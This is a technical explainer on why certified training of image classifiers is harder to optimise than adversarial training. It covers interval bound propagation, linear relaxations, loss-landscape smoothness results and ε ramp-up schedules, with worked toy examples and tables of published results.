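# Why certified training is harder to optimise than adversarial training, and what the loss landscape shows

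## The two training objectives and how their difficulty is measured

Adversarial training and certified training both aim to keep a neural network's answer the same when its input changes slightly. They address a well-known weakness of image classifiers, which is that someone who knows the network can make it mislabel a picture by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Both methods aim to lower the loss under the worst allowed change to the input, but for a network of useful size, nobody can compute that worst case quickly enough to train on it.

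Both methods approximate the worst-case loss over all allowed changes to the input. Adversarial training searches for a damaging change and trains on the one it finds, so its loss may be too low. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, which may be too high. Networks from certified training come with proofs of robustness but are usually much less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training on loose bounds often works better than training on tight ones, which is why so much of the research concerns optimisation.

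### The worst-case loss and why it needs a bound

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the shared goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the weights, x an input, y its label and δ the change to the input. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no coordinate of x moves by more than the perturbation radius ε, for example 8/255 of the pixel range. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the trainer chooses θ to minimise that maximum. If the trainer brings the whole expression to nearly zero, no allowed change fools the network on the data used to compute it.

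The inner maximum is the hardest part to compute. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear, and each ReLU whose input can take either sign within the allowed changes can double the number of pieces to check. With a hundred such units, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restate the result that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Complete verifiers, which solve the problem exactly, take exponential time in the worst case. They can check a finished network of moderate size, but training would require running them again for every image at every step.

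So training uses a bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the relation in one line, which in words reads:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

The worst-case loss is at least the loss an attack finds, because the attack evaluates the loss at one allowed input. It is at most the certified loss, because a certificate covers every output the network can produce for inputs within ε, usually along with some outputs it cannot produce.

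The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within ε of x, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. After several rounds of this, the training algorithm updates the weights on the altered image as though it were ordinary data.

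PGD can miss the true maximum loss, but Mądry and colleagues found evidence that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The searches ended at widely separated points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They granted that isolated higher maxima could exist, and these searches are weak evidence against maxima that gradients do not lead to. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small convolutional network. The worst change that PGD found with 200 steps and 10 restarts left an "eight" correctly classified, but exhaustive search within the same radius found a version that the network labelled "two".

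### Computing a certificate

A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. With two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)); with more classes, the sum inside the logarithm has one such exponential for each rival. The loss falls as margins grow, so a proven lower limit on each margin gives a proven upper limit on the loss.

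Interval bound propagation (IBP) gets that limit with the least computation. It tracks a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's value. For an affine layer, which multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds a vector b, Gowal and colleagues convert the interval into a centre μ = (u + l)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues also merge the last affine layer with the subtraction that forms the margin, which tightens the result without adding computation.

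Each rule is exact for a single neuron, but the bounds can become loose across a network because the intervals don't capture that two neurons may depend on the same input. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a library and benchmark for certified training, illustrates IBP with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. IBP gives y between 0 and 2, which is exact because each input appears only once, whereas real networks reuse every input thousands of times.

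Linear relaxation keeps some of this shared dependence. It encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the layer before. Affine layers are already linear, and so is a ReLU whose input has a fixed sign. Only an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, set the common choices side by side. DeepZ and CROWN share the same upper line, the chord that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph:

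ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

DeepZ uses the lower line uz/(u − l), which passes through the origin parallel to the upper line. CROWN uses 0 as the lower line when −l ≥ u and z otherwise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) explains that this choice minimises the area between the upper and lower lines.

To bound the margin from below, the method works backwards from the output. Layer by layer, it replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, until only a linear function of the input, g·x + c, remains. The minimum of that function over all changes within ε is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably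 Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, point out that IBP fits the same scheme, using flat lines, 0 and u, for an unstable ReLU. The sloping lines require more computation. CROWN repeats the backward pass for every layer, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes the intermediate bounds from IBP and makes one backward pass at the end, so its computation grows only linearly with depth.

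### One margin, four numbers

Take a network with a single input x, original value 0 and ε = 0.4, and suppose its margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), for x in [−0.4, 0.4].

The input to the left-hand ReLU runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so that unit is always on. The right-hand ReLU is unstable. The margin is x + 0.5 for negative x and stays at 0.5 for positive x, where the two slopes cancel. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, at x = −0.4.

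The slope at x = 0.1 is exactly zero, so a gradient attack that starts there does not move and returns 0.5. Random restarts help because half of all starting points fall to the left of zero, where the slope leads the attack to −0.4. The chance that ten restarts all fail is about one in a thousand.

For the linear relaxation, l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, so the upper line for ReLU(x) is 0.5x + 0.2. Substituting it gives m(x) ≥ x + 0.5 − (0.5x + 0.2) = 0.5x + 0.3, whose minimum over the interval is 0.1. This bound is exact because the worst input is x = −0.4, an end of the interval, where the upper line meets the ReLU. DeepZ and CROWN give the same bound because the unstable unit enters with a minus sign, so only the upper line matters.

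IBP bounds ReLU(x + 0.5) between 0.1 and 0.9 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 0.4, which gives m ≥ 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. This effectively sets x to −0.4 in the first term and to 0.4 in the second.

| How the margin is obtained | Smallest margin | Loss ln(1 + exp(−m)) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack from x = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| True worst case | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Linear relaxation (DeepZ or CROWN) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
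| IBP | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The network is robust at this input, and the linear relaxation proves it. IBP cannot, because its lower limit is negative.

A method that gives tighter bounds on average can still give looser ones in particular cases. For the margin ReLU(x) − x/2 on the same interval, the true minimum is 0. DeepZ gives this exact value, while CROWN and IBP both give −0.2. Jovanović and colleagues could prove a strict order for only a few pairs of methods. They otherwise measure tightness empirically by fixing a network, plotting the share of inputs each method certifies as ε grows, and taking the area under the curve.

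Training depends on how these numbers change when the weights change. If we put a weight a on the unstable unit, the margin becomes ReLU(x + 0.5) − a·ReLU(x). The loss as a function of a, for a from 0 to 2, is then a one-dimensional loss landscape.

| Weight a | True minimum | Linear relaxation | IBP | Attack from x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
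| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The true worst case does not depend on a in this range. IBP's bound is 0.1 − 0.4a, so gradient descent on the IBP loss shrinks a until the unstable unit is gone. The bound is then exact, but the network has lost a unit that did not worsen its true worst case. Gowal and colleagues report the same adaptation in full-size networks, where an IBP bound that is weak for an arbitrary network becomes tight for one trained on it.

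When a is just below 1, the attack moves left and reaches 0.1. At a = 1 it is stuck at 0.5, and above 1 it moves right. The training loss therefore drops abruptly from 0.64 to 0.47, although the true worst-case loss does not change.

Many recent methods train on a mixture of the two kinds of loss. MTL-IBP, which Mao and colleagues include in their benchmark, takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. For the original margin, an equal mixture gives 0.66, close to the true 0.64, but a mixture isn't guaranteed to be this close. It is neither a lower nor an upper bound, and a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

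### What "smooth" means

Papers on robust training explain good and bad results by how smooth the loss landscape is, but they do not all mean the same thing by "smooth".

One meaning of smoothness is that the loss varies little along a gradient step. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) measured this for ordinary training in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* At a given moment in training, they computed the gradient, moved the weights various distances along it and recorded the range of losses. The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current weights, so if the loss varies widely over the length of one step, a step that should have lowered it may raise it. Lee and colleagues use the same measurement on certified training and call it zeroth-order smoothness.

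Smoothness can also mean that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Santurkar and colleagues measured the distance between the gradient at a point and the gradients further along its direction, and computed the largest ratio of that change to the distance moved, which they call effective β-smoothness. In image classifiers with batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, the gradient change early in training was nearly two orders of magnitude smaller than in those without it, and the normalized networks tolerated larger steps and trained faster. Lee and colleagues compared successive gradients during training by distance and by angle. The angle matters for optimisers with momentum, which add up past gradients, because the sum doesn't give a useful direction if the gradients keep turning. They also proved that the guaranteed fall in loss per step shrinks as the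 curvature along the step grows, and they estimated that curvature from the change in the gradient.

Both of those meanings are measurements along a path, while the other two are mathematical properties. A loss is Lipschitz continuous if some constant K satisfies |L(θ₁) − L(θ₂)| ≤ K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ for all pairs of weights. This rules out jumps and limits steepness. Balauca and colleagues use "non-smoothness" to mean only a failure of this property. Gradient descent cannot detect a jump in advance, because the slope on one side gives no information about the loss on the other. The attack loss in the table above violates the Lipschitz condition at a = 1.

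Lipschitz continuity of the gradient is the stricter condition, under which the slope must also change at a rate of at most β. A gradient descent step of η times the gradient then lowers the loss by at least η(1 − βη/2) times the squared length of the gradient, so any η below 2/β makes progress. The function |w| does not meet this condition. Its value never changes faster than w does, so it is Lipschitz continuous, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.1 ends up moving back and forth across the minimum indefinitely. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses "smooth" in yet another, slightly weaker sense, for a function whose gradient exists and is continuous. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the Lipschitz definition and proves that the gradient of the adversarial loss may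 not be Lipschitz continuous at some points.

Claims about smoothness need several cautions. ReLUs put kinks in the loss landscape, so a ReLU network fails the strictest test even under ordinary training. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore measure an "effective" value along the path. All the measured quantities depend on the step length, and all except the angle also depend on the size of the loss. The size of the loss matters little in Santurkar and colleagues' study, which uses the same loss for both networks, but it matters when Lee and colleagues compare different certified losses. Theory and experiment may also concern different functions. Liu and colleagues' propositions are about the exact inner maximum, whereas their experiments use the loss that PGD finds. Finally, a smooth landscape need not contain a good solution, since even a constant loss passes all the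 tests above.

### Accuracy, and three reasons for a poor result

Papers report results as percentages of a test set. Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within ε. The true robust accuracy lies between certified and adversarial accuracy.

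The toy margin shows how adversarial accuracy can overstate robustness. If we subtract 0.2 from it everywhere, the true minimum becomes −0.1, so a misclassified input exists. But the attack started at x = 0.1 returns 0.3, so the original input counts as safe.

Mao and colleagues report clean, adversarial and certified accuracy for networks with the same architecture. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, PGD training reached 99.43% clean and 93.83% adversarial accuracy, and IBP training reached 98.54% and 94.30%. The two networks differed far more in certified accuracy, which was 93.80% for the IBP network and about zero for the PGD network. The IBP network's true robust accuracy is therefore known to within half a percentage point, while the PGD network's could be anything up to 93.83%. The figure of about zero is rough, because it comes from only the first ten images, none of which the verifier proved robust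 within 1,000 seconds each. A network with 10% certified accuracy would give the same result on ten random images about a third of the time.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, fell back on a linear relaxation, and counted any image still unproved as attackable. Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same network.

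When certified accuracy comes out low, the fault may lie in the objective, in the network or in the optimiser.

A training objective is wrong if minimising it produces weights that nobody wants. An attack loss can be near zero even though the attack has missed damaging inputs. An IBP loss penalises the network for an unstable unit that does no harm, as the table with the weight a shows. Better optimisation does not fix either fault and may make it worse.

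The network may also be unable to represent a good solution. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does. Certified training requires an even larger one, because the network must be robust in a way that the verifier can prove. Baader and colleagues (2020), cited by Jovanović and colleagues, proved that networks that IBP can certify can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But the theorem sets no limit on the network's size, so it guarantees little for an architecture of fixed size.

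The remaining possibility is that the optimiser failed, meaning that better weights exist for the same loss and network but training did not reach them. Producing such weights would show this directly. Comparing training on IBP bounds with training on CROWN bounds does not show it, because switching bounds changes both the objective and the landscape.

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy attainable over all possible weights is at least as high with the tighter one. This holds because, with the weights that are best for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every input that the looser one does. The theorem applies to hBox, a relaxation that treats affine layers exactly, uses IBP's flat bounds for unstable ReLUs, and is strictly tighter than IBP. If training with hBox nevertheless ends at a lower certified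 accuracy than training with IBP, the network's capacity cannot be the reason, because the IBP-trained weights would have scored at least as well under hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, tightness alone would determine how two such methods rank. That is right if the optimiser maximises certified accuracy. But real training minimises cross-entropy on the bounds, and the weights that minimise it may not give the highest certified accuracy. To show that the optimiser caused the failure, one would also have to evaluate hBox's training loss at the IBP-trained weights and find it lower there than at the hBox-trained weights.

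## How smooth the standard adversarial training loss is

Certified training is usually compared with adversarial training, which is itself harder to optimise than ordinary training on unaltered inputs. Liu and colleagues treated ordinary training as the case ε = 0 and studied how the loss landscape changes as the perturbation radius ε grows. They found that with larger ε, training progresses more slowly at the start, gradients stay large at the end, and the minima are sharper. Their experiments did not include a certified loss.

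### Why the gradient can jump

The worst-case loss is the largest of many functions of the weights, one for each allowed input. At any given weights, its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the current worst input. As the weights change, a different input may become the worst. Both inputs have the same loss at that point, so the worst-case loss is continuous there, but its gradient usually jumps because the gradients at the two inputs differ.

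In the toy network with the weight a, the attack loss jumped only because the attack got stuck, which cannot happen when the maximum is computed exactly.

A linear classifier shows the jump in the slope exactly. With label y = ±1, its margin on an unaltered input is y(w·x + b). As in the last step of a linear relaxation, changing every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ constraint) can lower this by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

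worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The slope of this margin in wⱼ is yxⱼ + ε when wⱼ is negative and yxⱼ − ε when it is positive. The slope drops by 2ε as wⱼ rises through zero because the worst-case value of coordinate j switches from one end of its range to the other.

Liu and colleagues plot a case with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). The worst-case loss is ln(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)), which has a kink at θ = 0, where its slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.6, these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so gradient descent passes through the kink and continues towards negative θ. For ε = 1.2, they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. This makes sense because the allowed inputs then run from −0.2 to 2.2, and no nonzero θ gives them all the same label. Liu and colleagues also proved that, for linear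 classifiers with three or more classes, setting every weight to zero minimises the loss when ε is large enough.

IBP is exact for a linear classifier. Its centre-and-radius rule gives the margin a centre of y(w·x + b) and a radius of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so its lower bound is the worst-case margin above. PGD can reach the same value, because the worst input is a corner of the allowed region and the sign of the gradient identifies that corner. The adversarial and certified losses are therefore the same, including their kinks, and differ only when the network has hidden layers. IBP then applies |W| in every layer, so its loss can have a kink wherever any single weight crosses zero.

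### A bound that grows with ε

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues assumed that the loss on a single input is well behaved in three ways. When the weights change, the loss changes at a rate of at most L_θ and its gradient at a rate of at most L_θθ. When the input changes, the gradient with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most L_θx. They then proved two inequalities for the worst-case loss L_ε:

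|L_ε(θ₁) − L_ε(θ₂)| ≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

The worst-case loss is as continuous as the ordinary loss, but its gradient may be discontinuous. To bound the change in the gradient, let x₁ be the worst input at θ₁ and x₂ the worst input at θ₂. Changing the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the gradient by at most L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Replacing x₁ with x₂ then changes it by at most 2εL_θx, because both inputs are within ε of the same image and so at most 2ε apart. The 2εL_θx term stays the same however close θ₁ and θ₂ are.

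Liu and colleagues next considered stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of inputs, over T steps of size 1/(L_θθ√T). When ε = 0, their argument shows that the average squared gradient approaches zero as T grows. When ε > 0, it only limits how often large gradients occur. For γ of at least 2, the published limit on the probability of a gradient longer than γεL_θx is 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4). Rearranging the last inequality in their proof instead gives 4/(γ − 2)², which is slightly weaker (6% rather than 5% at γ = 10) but leads to the same conclusion.

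Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as "non-vanishing", which is a stronger claim than they proved. An upper limit on large gradients allows them to persist but doesn't show that they do. The one-weight example shows that gradients can persist, since with ε = 1.2 the slope near the minimum is always close to −0.1 or 1.1.

### What happens in trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested these ideas with a small convolutional network (LeNet) on MNIST and two larger ones (VGG and ResNet18) on CIFAR-10, using PGD in place of the exact maximum. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, runs with a larger ε had smaller gradients, their weights stayed nearer their starting point, and their training error fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, runs with a larger ε had larger gradients, and with ε = 0 the gradient ended almost at zero.

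Jumps in the gradient could explain the end of training but not its slow start. The start resembles the linear case, where a large ε makes zero weights optimal, because networks usually begin with weights close to zero. Liu and colleagues add that adversarial training favours ReLUs that always output zero, because no attack can affect them. If every ReLU in a layer always outputs zero, the network gives the same output for every input and earlier layers stop learning. This happened mostly in narrow networks with a large ε.

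They also measured curvature through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose largest eigenvalues give the curvature in the directions where the loss curves most. On both datasets, the top 20 eigenvalues at the trained weights rose with ε. A difference in the size of the loss does not explain the rise. At random weights on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 2.3034 for ε = 0 and 2.3071 for ε = 8/255, and dividing the eigenvalues by such averages left the pattern unchanged.

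To check the mechanism, Liu and colleagues moved the trained weights equally far in opposite directions and compared the attacks that PGD found at each end. The attacks were nearly the same along a random direction, but they soon diverged along the direction of greatest curvature, where the error also rose sharply. This fits the explanation that the worst-case inputs switch as the weights change, although the test can't distinguish a sudden switch from a fast but continuous movement.

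To remedy this, they raised ε gradually from zero, as certified training also does. On CIFAR-10, ε reached 8/255 halfway through training and then stayed there. The accuracies below are percentages, with adversarial accuracy measured under the PGD attack used in training.

| Network | Clean, constant ε | Clean, linear ramp-up | Adversarial, constant ε | Adversarial, linear ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
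| LeNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 98.44 | 98.94 | 91.42 | 93.31 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 71.75 | 76.44 | 43.78 | 43.91 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 81.38 | 81.45 | 45.00 | 46.54 |
| ResNet18, three snapshots combined | 79.00 | 79.74 | 51.02 | 51.40 |

The ramp-up raised adversarial accuracy by less than two percentage points in every case, and for VGG the gain was within the variation between runs. VGG's clean accuracy rose by almost five points. The last row shows the full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, which resets both ε and the learning rate (the step size) twice and combines the three networks saved during training. Most of its gain comes from resetting the learning rate and combining the networks, which raised adversarial accuracy by six points even with ε held constant.

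The stronger evidence comes from narrow networks. When Liu and colleagues cut LeNet to a quarter or an eighth of its usual width, training with a constant ε of 0.4 failed to converge, while gradually increasing ε to 0.4 gave competitive results. Both methods used the same architecture, so better weights existed that constant-ε training did not reach. Ramping up the learning rate instead of ε did not give similar benefits.

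### How the shape of the constraint matters

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* objects to Liu and colleagues' argument because an upper bound with a constant term does not prove that the gradient jumps. If the worst input never moves more than C times as far as the weights do, the constant term disappears and the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, with constant L_θθ + C·L_θx. How the worst input moves depends on the shape of the allowed region.

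For a linear classifier with weights w, an ℓ2 constraint limits the Euclidean length of the change, so the allowed region is a ball. The worst input moves smoothly around the ball's surface as w turns, and the loss is smooth everywhere except at w = 0. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, the region is a cube and the worst input sits at a corner. As long as no weight changes sign, it stays there and the gradient is as smooth as in ordinary training. When a weight changes sign, the worst input jumps 2ε to another corner. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, found the same two patterns in linear regression. They also studied the ℓ1 constraint, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and produces kinks where two weights have equal magnitude. Training against all three kinds of attack combines their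 kinks.

For nonlinear models, both papers recover smoothness under extra conditions. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* proves that the loss is locally smooth if the worst input lies strictly inside the allowed region and the loss curves downwards in every direction around it. The paper proves a similar result for worst inputs on the surface of an ℓ2 ball, but not for those on the surface of an ℓ∞ cube. Xiao and colleagues assume that the loss is locally strongly concave in the input, meaning it curves downwards at or above some minimum rate.

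These conditions rarely hold for ReLU networks. Within each linear piece of such a network, cross-entropy is a convex function of the input, so it cannot curve downwards as the conditions require. Even without ReLUs, the loss may have several local maxima, and the attack may switch between them from one update to the next. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* acknowledges this and concludes that the adversarial loss tends to be non-smooth more often than the ordinary loss, especially under ℓ∞.

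To test whether smoothing helps, the same paper trains networks with EntropySGD, which replaces the loss at each point with a kind of average over nearby weights. The paper proves that the gradient of this averaged loss is Lipschitz continuous on any bounded set of weights. On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, from 48.0% to 49.2% with ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.3% with a wider network. Easier optimisation may not fully explain these gains. EntropySGD lowered accuracy on the training set while raising it on the test set, which suggests less overfitting.

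### ReLU networks and imperfect attacks

The kinks in a ReLU network break Liu and colleagues' assumptions. In an appendix, they allow for them by adding two constants, D_θθ and D_θx, for the largest jumps in the gradient caused by changes in the weights and in the input. The bound on the gradient change becomes

L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx + D_θθ + D_θx

The limit still rises with ε, but D_θθ remains when ε = 0. The theory therefore gives only a difference of degree between adversarial and ordinary training for ReLU networks, while it allows a difference in kind for smooth ones.

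Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, analysed ReLU networks by assuming that an attack barely changes which units are active, so that the network is approximately linear around each input. They also replaced PGD with plain gradient ascent, without the limit ε. Under these assumptions, the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of steps, mostly along the few input directions in which the loss curves most. Inputs that the network classifies with little confidence, and whose scores are sensitive to small changes, then dominate the weight update, which makes the weights more likely to oscillate along directions set by those few inputs.

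Cheng and colleagues tested a central formula on sixteen networks trained on MNIST, and its predictions differed from the measured effects by about 10% on average. With AlexNet and VGG-11, a weight change of a given size altered the gradient more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They did not prove that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights increases. They also found that normalised attacks, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, reduce the imbalance between inputs. Their account holds the set of active units fixed, so it covers curvature but not the jumps caused by unstable ReLUs switching on or off.

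Liu and colleagues' bound on the gradient still holds when the attack misses the true maximum, provided that training treats the attack as fixed when it computes the gradient. This is because the derivation requires only that both attacked inputs lie within ε of the original. Their proof that the loss is continuous no longer works in this case, because it relies on x₁ being at least as damaging as x₂ at θ₁. That is true of an exact maximum but not always of PGD, as the toy network showed. The argument about stochastic gradient descent requires a continuous loss, so it does not strictly cover PGD training either.

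### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, extended the gradient bound by replacing 2ε with the distance between the two worst-case changes. They applied it to sparse attacks, which may alter a few pixels by any amount. The two changes can affect entirely different pixels, so the distance between them can be much larger than for ℓ∞ attacks. The new bound also contains a constant, 4L_θ, that remains at ε = 0 even though their assumptions make the loss smooth there. This leaves the bound open to the objection raised in 2021.

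Their experiments are nevertheless consistent with a rougher landscape. With a one-step attack, performance on clean CIFAR-10 images fluctuated widely throughout training. The resulting network had 0.0% accuracy under a strong sparse attack, compared with 36.2% after training with twenty-step attacks. Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to a fault in the objective, because the one-step attack perturbs the wrong pixels, and argue that the rough landscape makes the collapse worse. Smoothing the loss with softer labels and a term that balances clean against adversarial performance prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

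Plots of flat loss landscapes need to be interpreted more cautiously. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) plots the loss around its trained weights and shows that it varies less than after standard PGD training. However, the plots follow two random directions, and Liu and colleagues had found that random directions look flat even when the direction of greatest curvature is steep.

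Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, qualify the earlier finding that adversarial training leads to sharper minima. They trained networks by gradient descent on the whole dataset with a constant step η and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, computed with the attacks held fixed. In ordinary training, this eigenvalue rises and then hovers around 2/η, the level above which a step can overshoot. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then fell, with oscillations, to well below 2/η across different architectures, datasets and attacks. Liu and colleagues used random batches and optimisers such as Adam, often with decreasing steps, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that final sharpness depends on the optimiser as well as on ε. A Hessian computed with fixed attacks also misses the jumps that occur when the attack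 switches, so low sharpness does not imply a smooth adversarial loss.

Feng and Paudice study gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss of a linear classifier, using data that some linear classifier separates robustly. They prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. On any one dataset, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. But no single rate holds for all datasets, because for every radius and number of steps, there is a dataset whose loss is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the radius. The loss can also increase infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step, and large steps can speed up convergence. The proof of slow convergence relies on properties specific to the ℓ∞ norm. IBP computes exactly the same loss for a linear classifier,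 so the theorem also applies to certified training of that model.

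## Training with interval bounds: unstable starts, schedules and convergence

Once a network has hidden layers, the certified and adversarial losses differ. IBP multiplies interval widths by the absolute values of the weights at every layer, so the intervals in a deep network with random weights can become very wide. IBP training that starts at the full radius often fails, even though the loss is built entirely from continuous operations (sums, products, absolute values, ReLUs and a cross-entropy). A continuous loss can still be very steep, and its gradient can still lead training to a poor solution.

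### How the intervals grow

If a neuron has n inputs whose intervals all have the same width, IBP multiplies that width by the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. A common initialisation draws each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), so the neuron's interval is ½√n times as wide as each input's. The neuron's actual value does not grow with n like this, because positive and negative terms largely cancel. IBP loses that cancellation because it lets every input take its worst value at once.

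The ReLU then halves the width on average, because with random weights an interval centred at c is as likely as one of equal width centred at −c, and after the ReLU the widths of the two add up to the width each had before it. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines the two steps into a growth factor of ¼√n per layer for this initialisation.

The table applies their factors to CNN-7, a seven-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. The table leaves out batch normalization and the final classification layer.

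| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Growth factor | Average width after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | – | 0.063 |
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 1.30 | 0.082 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 0.49 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 2.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 25 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 211 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 9,560 |

Six layers widen the intervals about 150,000-fold. Meanwhile, the variance of the actual values falls to about a sixth from each hidden layer to the next.

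With intervals this wide, the lower bound on a margin is tens of thousands below zero, and the cross-entropy is about equally large. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Gradient descent can therefore remove most of the loss by shrinking weights and switching off ReLUs, without learning to tell the classes apart. The landscape is also very steep, because raising all the weights in one layer by 1% widens the final intervals by 1%, which is almost 100 units here.

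### Raising ε gradually

Gowal and colleagues avoid this start with two schedules. Their training loss is

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

where the clean loss is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. Training begins with a warm-up at κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. During the ramp-up, κ falls linearly to ½ or to 0 while ε rises linearly to its target.

At ε = 0, every interval has zero width and the two losses are equal for any weights. At initialisation, the average widths are proportional to ε, so at a thousandth of the target radius they are a thousandth of those in the table. Starting with a small ε gives the weights time to adapt before it rises further. In the toy network with weight a, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − ε − aε, so the pressure to shrink a also grows in proportion to ε.

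Gowal and colleagues tested the parts of their method on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with three sizes of network. Without the ε schedule, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is the share of ones in the test set, so the best of these networks probably labelled every image "one". With the schedule, the largest network reached a median certified accuracy of 83.67% over ten runs, and half the runs fell between 83.26% and 84.00%. Papers on these methods usually report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. The other two changes, a cross-entropy loss and the merged last layer, together added five percentage points for the smallest network and two for the largest.

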